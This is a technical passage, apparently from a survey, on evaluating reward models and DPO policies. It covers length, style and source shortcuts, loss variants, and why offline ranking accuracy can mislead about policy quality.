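*Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this shortcut on a benchmark in which judges are given two descriptions of the emotions in a video clip and predict which one people preferred. Seven systems wrote the descriptions, and the two in a pair always came from different systems. A logistic regression that saw only the descriptions' lengths and the names of the systems scored 65.8 on a weighted F1 measure, which is close to accuracy here. A fine-tuned language model with 7 billion parameters scored 66.5 after reading the descriptions, and one that also received the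 video and audio scored 66.8.

The fine-tuned judges never saw the systems' names, but the names were easy to infer. A simple classifier based on word frequencies identified which system wrote a description 99.5% of the time. On 552 pairs, the person had preferred the description from the system that wins less often. The trained judges chose the other system's description on 63% to 80% of these pairs.

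That last result probably overstates the problem. One person labelled each pair, so the 552 pairs include labelling mistakes where the usual winner really was better. A better system should also win more often, so some reliance on its style is reasonable. The stronger evidence is that the video made no measurable difference. Among 310 pairs of similar length, the text-only judge scored 65.6 and the audio-visual one 65.3. Describing emotion is a narrow task, however, so the result may not hold as strongly in ordinary chat.

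Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied two chat datasets, PRISM and Community. They trained the same reward model, based on Llama 3.2 1B, on 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset. Each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five, which let them measure how much training on a pair improved the model's prediction for it.

The reward models did better on training pairs when people's preferences were stronger, but preference strength made little difference on unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues infer that the models memorize easy pairs because enlarging the margins on those pairs is a safe way to reduce the loss. The PRISM training loss included preference strength, which could produce some of this pattern, but the pattern also appeared in Community, where the training loss did not include it.

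PRISM has responses from 21 language models, and which models wrote the two responses was the strongest predictor of how the reward models performed. The reward models favoured responses from the language models that people usually prefer. When people preferred the response from a less popular model, the reward models performed fairly well on pairs they had been trained on but badly on new ones. Performance also dropped when the same model had written both responses, especially on training pairs. PRISM's same-model pairs come from later turns in a conversation, so the change of turn may explain part of the drop.

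Length and compliance showed a similar pattern. The reward models could predict unseen pairs in which a long, compliant response won, but they had to memorize cases in which people preferred a refusal or a very short answer. These are correlations, and the team did not alter the responses to see whether the scores would change.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a language model pad correct answers to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477 without changing the result. An older public reward model based on DeBERTa performed at chance when choosing between correct and incorrect answers of ordinary length, but it usually chose correctly when the correct answer was padded. Several newer reward models instead penalized the padding, perhaps because their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length.

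Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6% across the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. The scores also depended on how closely a response resembled particular language models' writing. Removing one direction from the network's internal representation reduced the length bias, but not the bias related to model style. Malik and colleagues found that reward models also lean slightly towards the outputs of their own base model.

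A reward model can favor an answer's style over its correctness. In the benchmark RM-Bench, the correct answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs and the plainer style in hard pairs. A 2-billion-parameter reward model that Xie and colleagues trained with the standard loss scored 84.6% on the easy pairs, 59.5% on pairs with matching styles and 29.5% on the hard pairs. The model usually chose the wrong answer when that answer was more elaborate, which its average score of 57.9% does not show.

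### Ranking good reward models

If most test pairs are easy, the score hardly reflects how well a reward model ranks close pairs, which is the ability that matters for policy training. Suppose two reward models both rank 99% of easy pairs correctly, but one gets 75% of close pairs right and the other 60%. On a test set with 95% easy pairs, they score 97.8% and 97.05%. With 2,000 pairs and independent mistakes, the 95% interval on that difference is about ±0.9 points, so the ranking could be due to chance. If 80% of the pairs from a policy's outputs were close, the same two models would score 79.8% and 67.8%. The crowded top scores on RewardBench are a real example of this ceiling effect.

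Held-out loss also depends on the scale of the scores, so using it instead of accuracy does not solve this. Suppose a reward model has 95% accuracy and a margin of 3 or −3 on every pair. Its confidence is 95.3%, close to its accuracy, and its loss is 0.20. If further training doubles every margin, accuracy stays at 95%, but confidence rises to 99.8% and the loss to 0.30. On training pairs that the model has memorized, larger margins lower the loss, so training continues to increase them.

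Dividing all scores by a constant fitted on held-out pairs can undo a uniform growth in margins, but it can't calibrate both easy and close pairs if they need different constants. Suppose a model is right on 99% of easy pairs at margin 6 and only 60% of close pairs at margin 3. The easy pairs need a divisor of about 1.3, and the close pairs need about 7.4. A constant fitted to a log of mostly easy pairs would leave the reward model far too confident about the current policy's outputs.

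Larger margins also change policy training. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the KL penalty $\beta$, so the policy moves further from its starting point unless the developer rescales the scores first.

### Checking accuracy by difficulty

A developer can split the held-out pairs by the size of the reward model's margin and compare accuracy in each group with the model's confidence. Splitting the pairs by how strongly people preferred the winner, as Meta did for *Llama 2*, separates easy pairs from close ones without relying on the reward model.

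A direct test for the source shortcut is to measure accuracy on pairs in which one model wrote both responses. If accuracy is near 50% on these pairs but high on mixed pairs, in which different models wrote the two responses, the reward model has probably learned to recognize the writers. Accuracy could also be lower because same-model pairs are harder to judge, so the developer should compare same-model and mixed pairs with similar preference strength. Verhoeven and colleagues also suggest building test sets from language models whose outputs are not in the training data.

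A baseline that sees only length and source, like the one Yang and colleagues used, takes very little work and gives the reward model's accuracy a point of comparison. If the baseline reaches 66% and the reward model 67%, the result is little evidence that the reward model judges content. Yang and colleagues also recommend reporting separate results for pairs in which the usual loser won, and having several people label those pairs.

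*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) rewrites responses without changing their meaning and measures how far the margins move and how often the preference flips. The test also works on the current policy's outputs, and it needs no new labels if the rewrites preserve the meaning. It detects sensitivity to style, but a reward model can be stable under such rewrites and still prefer wrong answers.

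During training, the developer can also sum $1-\sigma(m)$ over the logged pairs and find the share from pairs with negative margins. If that share is about half, as in the calculation above, a person should read a sample of those pairs before training continues.

### Changing the loss

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected a strength $k$ with each preference: 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. They compared the plain loss with two versions that use this strength:

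$$\text{margin loss: } -\log\sigma(m-k), \qquad \text{scaled loss: } -k\log\sigma(m).$$

At a reward gap of 3, a strongly preferred pair has a gradient of 0.047 under the plain loss, 0.14 under the scaled loss and 0.5 under the margin loss. The margin loss saturates later because it requires a larger gap. The scaled loss is equivalent to including the pair three times in the data.

The first two columns of results below come from this team's 70-billion-parameter reward models. One set started from an ordinary chat model and the other from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The last two columns come from a similar comparison by Xie and colleagues, who used smaller models and a different dataset. All figures are RewardBench averages.

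| Loss | 70B, from chat model | 70B, from rating model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 | 72.3 | 75.2 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 | 71.2 | 74.2 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| Label smoothing | – | – | 70.0 | 74.4 |
| Distance-normalized | – | – | 73.6 | 77.0 |

The scaled loss beats the plain one in three of the four columns, by about a point at most. In the first column, its gains come from the Chat-Hard and Safety categories, but its Reasoning score falls from 97.9 to 96.0. The margin loss has no consistent benefit. *APLOT* (2025) sets the margin adaptively, but the same formula applies, so the gradient still vanishes once the score gap is well beyond the chosen margin.

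Both losses need extra annotation and give the most weight to the pairs people find easiest. They make better use of the log's information about preference strength, but they don't supply the missing close comparisons. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also removed many close comparisons before training. They dropped the 10% of tasks on which even the three most similar annotations were far apart, and excluded the 22% whose average preference rounded to zero. This raised a standard measure of agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.88, but it left both the training and validation sets without the comparisons people found hardest.

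Label smoothing replaces each label with a probability, giving the recorded winner $1-\alpha$ and the other response $\alpha$. The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin $m$ becomes $\sigma(m)-(1-\alpha)$, which is zero at $m=\log((1-\alpha)/\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, margins stop growing at 2.94, as they did when 5% of labels were wrong. But smoothing barely reduces the gradient from a wrong label. For a mislabelled pair at margin −3, the gradient's magnitude is 0.90, compared with 0.95 without smoothing. This may be why smoothing lowered the averages in both of Xie and colleagues' comparisons. Wang, Zheng and colleagues had better results when they applied it only to pairs with very high or negative average margins.

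The last row of the table shows NormBT, Xie and colleagues' own method, which divides each pair's loss by the distance between its two representations. It improved accuracy on RewardBench's Reasoning pairs by an average of more than 5 points, and reward models trained with it chose better responses in best-of-N up to about 5 nats. It raised the score on RM-Bench's hard pairs only from 29.5% to 32.5%, so most of the reliance on style remained. Because the method gives more weight to pairs of similar responses, it also amplifies any errors in their labels.

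### Changing the pairs

Filtering out easy pairs after the reward model has learned them saves computation and removes the training pressure to keep enlarging their margins. If the developer removes easy pairs from the start, the model may never learn obvious distinctions, such as refusing to give out a private address. The remaining pairs also have a higher share of wrong labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues' middle groups show the danger, since a reward model trained only on pairs with average margins near zero was no more accurate than chance.

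Correcting or removing pairs with very negative margins carries the opposite risk, because some of them are the short answers, refusals and upsets that contradict a shortcut. Flipping those labels would strengthen the shortcut. Even among the 500 lowest-margin pairs, GPT-4's choice matched the human label 16% of the time. Training ten reward models to find suspect pairs also takes a lot of compute, and people should ideally check the pairs before any labels are changed.

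Research on DPO has produced opposite rules for selecting data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that 5,000 easy pairs gave better policies than 5,000 hard ones, though it argues against simply discarding the hard pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) keeps only the hardest pairs. Label quality may explain some of the conflict, because a wrong label can make a pair look hard.

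New pairs from the current policy address the source shortcut most directly, because both responses come from the same source. They don't have to replace the stored pairs. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, a reward model whose training data included one-quarter stored pairs was almost as accurate on the policy's outputs as one trained only on policy pairs.

Human labels on close pairs are noisier. If 95% of people prefer one response, a single label identifies it 95% of the time, but if only 55% do, matching that reliability takes a majority vote of about 270 people. Training does not require that much certainty about any one pair, because errors partly cancel across many pairs whose responses differ in similar ways. With a fixed labeling budget, single labels on many close pairs may improve the reward model more than repeated labels on a few, though the test set still needs several labels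 per pair.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also tried using the policy's new responses without labelling them. They observed that the reward model gives similar scores to the policy's responses once the policy has changed. Their method, MetaRM, first adjusts the reward model to spread those scores apart. It then computes the ordinary loss on the old pairs at the adjusted parameters and uses the gradient to update the original parameters. They report better policies over three to four rounds of training. The method needs no new labels but, like reward variance, gives no evidence that the wider gaps favour the better response.

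## What offline accuracy says about a policy trained on stored pairs

DPO uses no separate reward model, but a developer can track how accurately the policy itself ranks the stored pairs during training. High accuracy means that training has separated the preferred stored responses from the rejected ones, but the policy may still write poor responses.

### The policy as its own reward model

Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward implied by a DPO policy is

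$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Since the start of training, the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses have changed by $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$, respectively. The margin is $m = \beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$, and accuracy is the share of pairs with $m > 0$. The DPO loss already uses these margins, so tracking accuracy on the training pairs requires no extra forward passes.

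This accuracy depends on how training changes the probabilities, not on the probabilities themselves. Before training, every margin is zero, so accuracy is 50% with ties counted as half, however good the starting policy is. Suppose the starting policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −40, and training moves these to −58 and −41. The pair now counts as correct, although the policy is still about 24 million times as likely to write the rejected response.

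*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient of the DPO loss weights each pair by $\beta(1-\sigma(m))$, so a pair's influence fades as its margin $m$ grows, just as in reward-model training. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 3 requires $\Delta_w - \Delta_l = 30$ nats. Two 100-token responses reach that margin if their log-probabilities move in opposite directions by an average of 0.15 nats per token. If different models wrote the two responses, a slight shift towards one model's usual wording could produce such a margin.

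### How both probabilities can fall

The margin depends only on the difference between the two changes, so very different policies can have the same margin. All three rows below have $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 3 and a loss of 0.049.

| Change for preferred response (nats) | Change for rejected response (nats) | New probability of preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | −20 | 22,000 times higher |
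| −10 | −40 | 22,000 times lower |
| −50 | −80 | 5 × 10²¹ times lower |

Some fall is unavoidable when the stored responses resemble the starting policy's own. If both responses in each pair are samples from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the average changes satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_w] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_w-\Delta_l] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

The KL divergence here averages over the starting policy's responses instead of the current policy's. When the average difference is 30 nats, preferred responses become less likely on average once this divergence exceeds 15 nats.

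The lost probability goes to responses outside the log, which may be better or worse. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *The Importance of Online Data* with three responses that have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1) and start out equally likely. Suppose the log compares only the first two, and people prefer the second. Training then raises the weight on the second feature relative to the first. Once the second response is 2.7 times as likely as the first, the three probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. Both stored responses have become less likely, and the policy mostly produces the third, which nobody has judged. Accuracy on the stored pairs is 100% whether the third response is the best of the three, in which case DPO has generalized well, or the worst, in which case the policy has become much worse.

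Pan and colleagues prove that DPO leaves the probability of a response unchanged if the data do not cover it. The proof can't apply to policies whose responses share features, since the uncovered response doubled its probability in this example. Another of their results is more useful here. If preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is proportional to

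$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The implied reward is therefore the log of the ratio of a response's frequency among the preferred responses to its frequency among the rejected ones. For a response that appears in neither group, this ratio is undefined, so the logged comparisons don't determine its reward.

In their experiments, improving the preferred responses consistently led to better policies, while the quality of the rejected responses made little difference. Worse rejected responses would usually make the pairs easier to rank, so a developer could use them to raise offline accuracy without improving the policy.

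### Online and offline training compared

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind compared offline accuracy with the quality of policies' outputs. They used four datasets: OpenAI's summarization comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and votes from Chatbot Arena. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, trained on the original labels, relabelled the pairs and served as the gold standard.

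In the offline runs, a policy with 770 million parameters trained directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online runs, a proxy preference model of the same size trained on those pairs, then labelled fresh samples from the policy as the policy trained. Both used the same loss and the same original labels.

The team measured each policy's win rate against a strong baseline on 2,048 prompts, with the gold model as judge, and compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting point. Online policies generally won more often at the same KL divergence, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The advantage was largest on summarization and helpfulness. The offline runs benefited from a search over learning rates, KL penalties and training lengths, while the online runs used one fixed setting. For both online and offline policies, the win rate eventually fell as they moved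 further from the starting point.

Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly, while online policies ranked fewer than 50% correctly, even though the online policies performed better. Each estimate came from 256 pairs, so its 95% interval is about ±6 points, and the online policies may have been at chance. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

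An online policy trains on the responses it currently writes, so it doesn't learn to rank old responses that it has become unlikely to produce. Preferred stored responses became less likely under both online and offline training, and the drop was larger offline. The online policies were better despite this drop, so a developer who treated it as a sign of failure would have rejected them too.

Testing the implied reward on fresh pairs would not have helped either, because even the online policies did no better than chance when Tang and colleagues had policies rank their own samples. In theory, a policy that optimizes its objective perfectly would rank these pairs correctly if the gold preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, so all the policies were far from that optimum. On-policy accuracy is useful for assessing a separate model that supplies the training signal, but here it could not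 be used to tell which policy wrote better responses.

The proxy preference model ranked the online policy's samples more accurately than either type of policy did. The model's accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the stored data, which may partly explain why the win rate eventually declined.

### What did not close the gap

Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for why online training outperforms offline training, including that it covers a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained an offline policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, so only the order had changed. On most datasets, the shuffled pairs gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, although a small amount of shuffling did no harm. On Chatbot Arena, training on the shuffled pairs came much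 closer to online performance.

Training on higher-quality responses did not close the gap either. The team sampled both responses in each pair from the final online policies and had the gold model label them. Offline policies trained on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting policy. Results were better when at least one response came from the starting policy, but making the two responses more different in quality did not have the same effect.

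These results suggest that stored pairs are most useful when they are close to what the policy writes at the start of training. The original datasets already had this advantage because the team had fine-tuned the starting policy on both the preferred and rejected responses. The gap could be larger with logs from unrelated models.

The team also tried a loss that trains the policy to imitate only the better of two responses. Offline training still did worse than online training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it did about as well or slightly better. With this loss, training on the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so coverage may matter more for imitation than for losses that compare two responses.

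The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters. On two of three tasks, training on the shuffled data closed more of the gap for larger policies. Tang and colleagues interpret their experiments as evidence against the coverage explanation, but given these exceptions, coverage could still explain part of the gap, especially in large models. All the policies are small by 2026 standards.

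### Why saturation is not the explanation

The flat tail of the logistic loss can't explain these results, because Tang and colleagues used identity preference optimization (IPO), which has a squared loss. In the form given in their appendix, the loss on a pair is

$$\left(m - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2,$$

with $m$ defined as for DPO. Its derivative is $2m-1$. At a margin of 3, the DPO loss pushes the margin up with a strength of only 0.047, while IPO pushes it back down with a strength of 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target margin of ½ corresponds to a difference of 5 nats between $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$.

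The offline policies ranked only 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly, so roughly a third of the pairs had negative margins. In IPO, a pair stops affecting the policy when its margin reaches the target, but a pair with a negative margin has a larger gradient than it did at the start of training. The stored pairs therefore still provided plenty of training signal, yet the offline policies produced worse responses than the online policies.

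Saturation may still add to the problem in DPO, particularly when the pairs are easy. But a loss that does not flatten is unlikely to solve the problem, because the policy would still be learning from responses it no longer generates.

### Errors outside the stored responses

Song and colleagues explain the online advantage by how well the starting policy covers the responses that a trained policy might write. They assume that the reward, whether learned or implied, has a small average squared error $\varepsilon$ on the starting policy's responses. With $J$ for the true reward minus the KL penalty and $\pi^*$ for the best policy, they prove that

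$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = O\big(C\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

The constant $C$ is the largest factor by which a policy can make any response more likely than it was under the starting policy. For DPO, $C$ must hold for every possible policy. For online training with a bounded reward, it only has to hold for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting policy, because the KL penalty keeps the trained policy within that distance.

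A version of their counterexample shows why offline error can be misleading. Suppose the starting policy writes A and B half the time each and never writes C. A and B both have a true reward of 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. If a DPO policy's implied rewards for A and B are both −0.01, each is off by only 0.01, and the errors cancel when the two are compared. But A and B have each lost 9.5% of their probability, so the policy now writes C 9.5% of the time. An online KL penalty would penalize the policy as soon as it wrote C. DPO applies its penalty only through the stored responses, so it doesn't penalize the shift to C.

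The bounds can't predict the size of the gap in a real language model. If the starting policy writes some response with probability $10^{-40}$, the constant for DPO is at least $10^{40}$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the constant for online training can also be very large.

Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss, computed on fresh samples from the policy. On summarization, it raised the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model from 42.2% to 46.4% and lowered its KL divergence from 45 to 27 nats. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5% and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49 nats. The fresh samples had no preference labels, so the gain must come from applying the penalty to the policy's own outputs.

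HyPO's win rate was still lower than those published for PPO, and Tang and colleagues found that online methods outperformed offline ones even at equal KL divergence. Excessive drift probably explains only part of the gap.

### Why a separate reward model can help

The online advantage is puzzling because the reward model learns from the same comparisons as the offline policy, and sampling from the policy produces new text but no new human judgments. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that online and offline training give the same policy if the reward models and policies can represent the same set of reward functions and each optimization succeeds exactly. The best policy for a reward $r$ then has $r$ as its implied reward, so fitting $r$ first and optimizing a policy against it is equivalent to fitting the policy directly.

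The equality did not hold in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on the summarization data, using DPO for both offline and online training. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model trained on the stored pairs ranked them, and DPO used the top and bottom ones. The online policies scored higher than offline policies trained for the same number of steps when GPT-4o judged them. An online round also improved policies that had already finished offline training. When they trained on smaller fractions of the data, the online advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points.

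Nearly tripling the number of online training pairs with new prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that more samples simply make optimization easier. An extra online round still helped when the log was narrower and contained only the starting policy's samples.

Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and online training then looks for a policy that scores well under that rule. Offline training has to learn the more complicated policy directly from the same pairs. This difference should disappear with unlimited data.

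They tested the idea on two tasks where judging a summary should be no easier than writing one. With two-word summaries, online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. Online training brought no improvement when the true reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Both results fit the theory, but other explanations are possible. Two-word summaries leave little room for improvement, and a reward model without access to the reference summary may be too inaccurate to help.

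The same study gives good evidence for offline measurement. Swamy and colleagues compared ordinary reward models with the implied rewards of DPO policies and of policies trained without a reference. The ordinary models did best on held-out stored pairs and the DPO rewards did worst. The three types ranked in the same order in best-of-N as $N$ increased, whether the samples came from the starting policy or from an offline DPO policy.

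This doesn't contradict Tang and colleagues, who asked whether a policy that ranks stored responses well also writes good ones. Writing good responses requires a different ability from ranking them. In best-of-N, the model under test ranks responses that another model has written, which is close to what offline accuracy measures.

### When stored pairs work better

Pairs written by another model are sometimes better training data than fresh pairs. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared pairs written by the policy with pairs written by a much stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Each model wrote five responses per prompt, and the ArmoRM reward model picked the best and worst to form a pair. For a lightly trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the Qwen pairs gave a clearly higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The policy's own pairs worked better for Llama 3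 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, which had already been trained extensively.

InCo-DPO, a method from Wang, Li and colleagues, combines the two sources. The stronger model writes the first two to eight tokens of a response, and the policy continues from there at a lower temperature. This raises ArmoRM's scores while keeping most of the text close to what the policy would write. They measure that closeness with the token-based weight from WPO, which is usually above 0.9 for the policy's own responses and below 0.6 for those of other models. They report that combining the sources produces better policies than using either alone.

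Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar split across five models in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*. They trained each model with DPO on either stored UltraFeedback pairs or the model's own pairs, with labels from the preference model PairRM. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model before this round | Before | After stored pairs | After own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
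| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, fine-tuned only | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Zephyr after a round on stored pairs | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Zephyr after a round on its own pairs | 13.7% | 22.2% | 19.2% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

Zephyr did best when trained on stored pairs first and then on its own pairs. Sun and colleagues suggest that a weak policy first needs varied examples of good and bad responses because it rarely writes a good one itself, and that its own samples become more useful once it can.

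A further comparison suggests that high-quality stored responses are not enough on their own to produce a high win rate. When Llama 3 wrote both responses in each pair, Zephyr's first-round win rate rose only to 13.5%, about the same as with its own pairs. The UltraFeedback pairs, which were lower in quality but more varied, led to a much higher win rate. The Mistral result in *InCo-DPO* seems to conflict with this, but its stronger model was nine times the size of Llama 3 8B, and a different reward model chose the pairs.

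Sun and colleagues also propose a test for deciding which data to use. For each prompt, a preference model compares two responses from the policy with two stored ones. If the policy's responses win more than half the time, the developer should train on the policy's own pairs. The test picked the better data in 14 of 15 DPO comparisons, although four of the differences were under one point. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on the model's own pairs, when the policy won 58% of comparisons but stored pairs led to the larger gain. The results also depend on PairRM's judgment, since the study used no new human labels.

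### Choosing a checkpoint

Offline accuracy is a useful check that DPO training is working. If it stays near 50% on the training pairs, possible causes include reversed labels, a learning rate that is too low or very noisy data. If it rises on the training pairs but not on held-out ones, the policy is probably memorizing the log. Accuracy is also a sensible way to choose a checkpoint to use as a judge, for example to rank another model's responses in best-of-N, provided those responses resemble those in the held-out pairs.

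Offline accuracy is a poor way to choose the checkpoint that will write the responses. The last checkpoint in an offline run may have the highest accuracy because it has moved furthest from the starting policy, even though its own outputs are already getting worse. Using accuracy to choose between an offline run and an online one is riskier still, since in Tang and colleagues' experiments this would have meant choosing the worse method.

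Recording the KL divergence and the average change in the log-probabilities of preferred responses helps distinguish checkpoints with similar accuracy. Neither measures whether the new responses are better. A developer can test this by having two checkpoints answer the same prompts and asking people which answers they prefer. This comparison tests the responses users would receive, and about 500 prompts are enough to detect a large difference.
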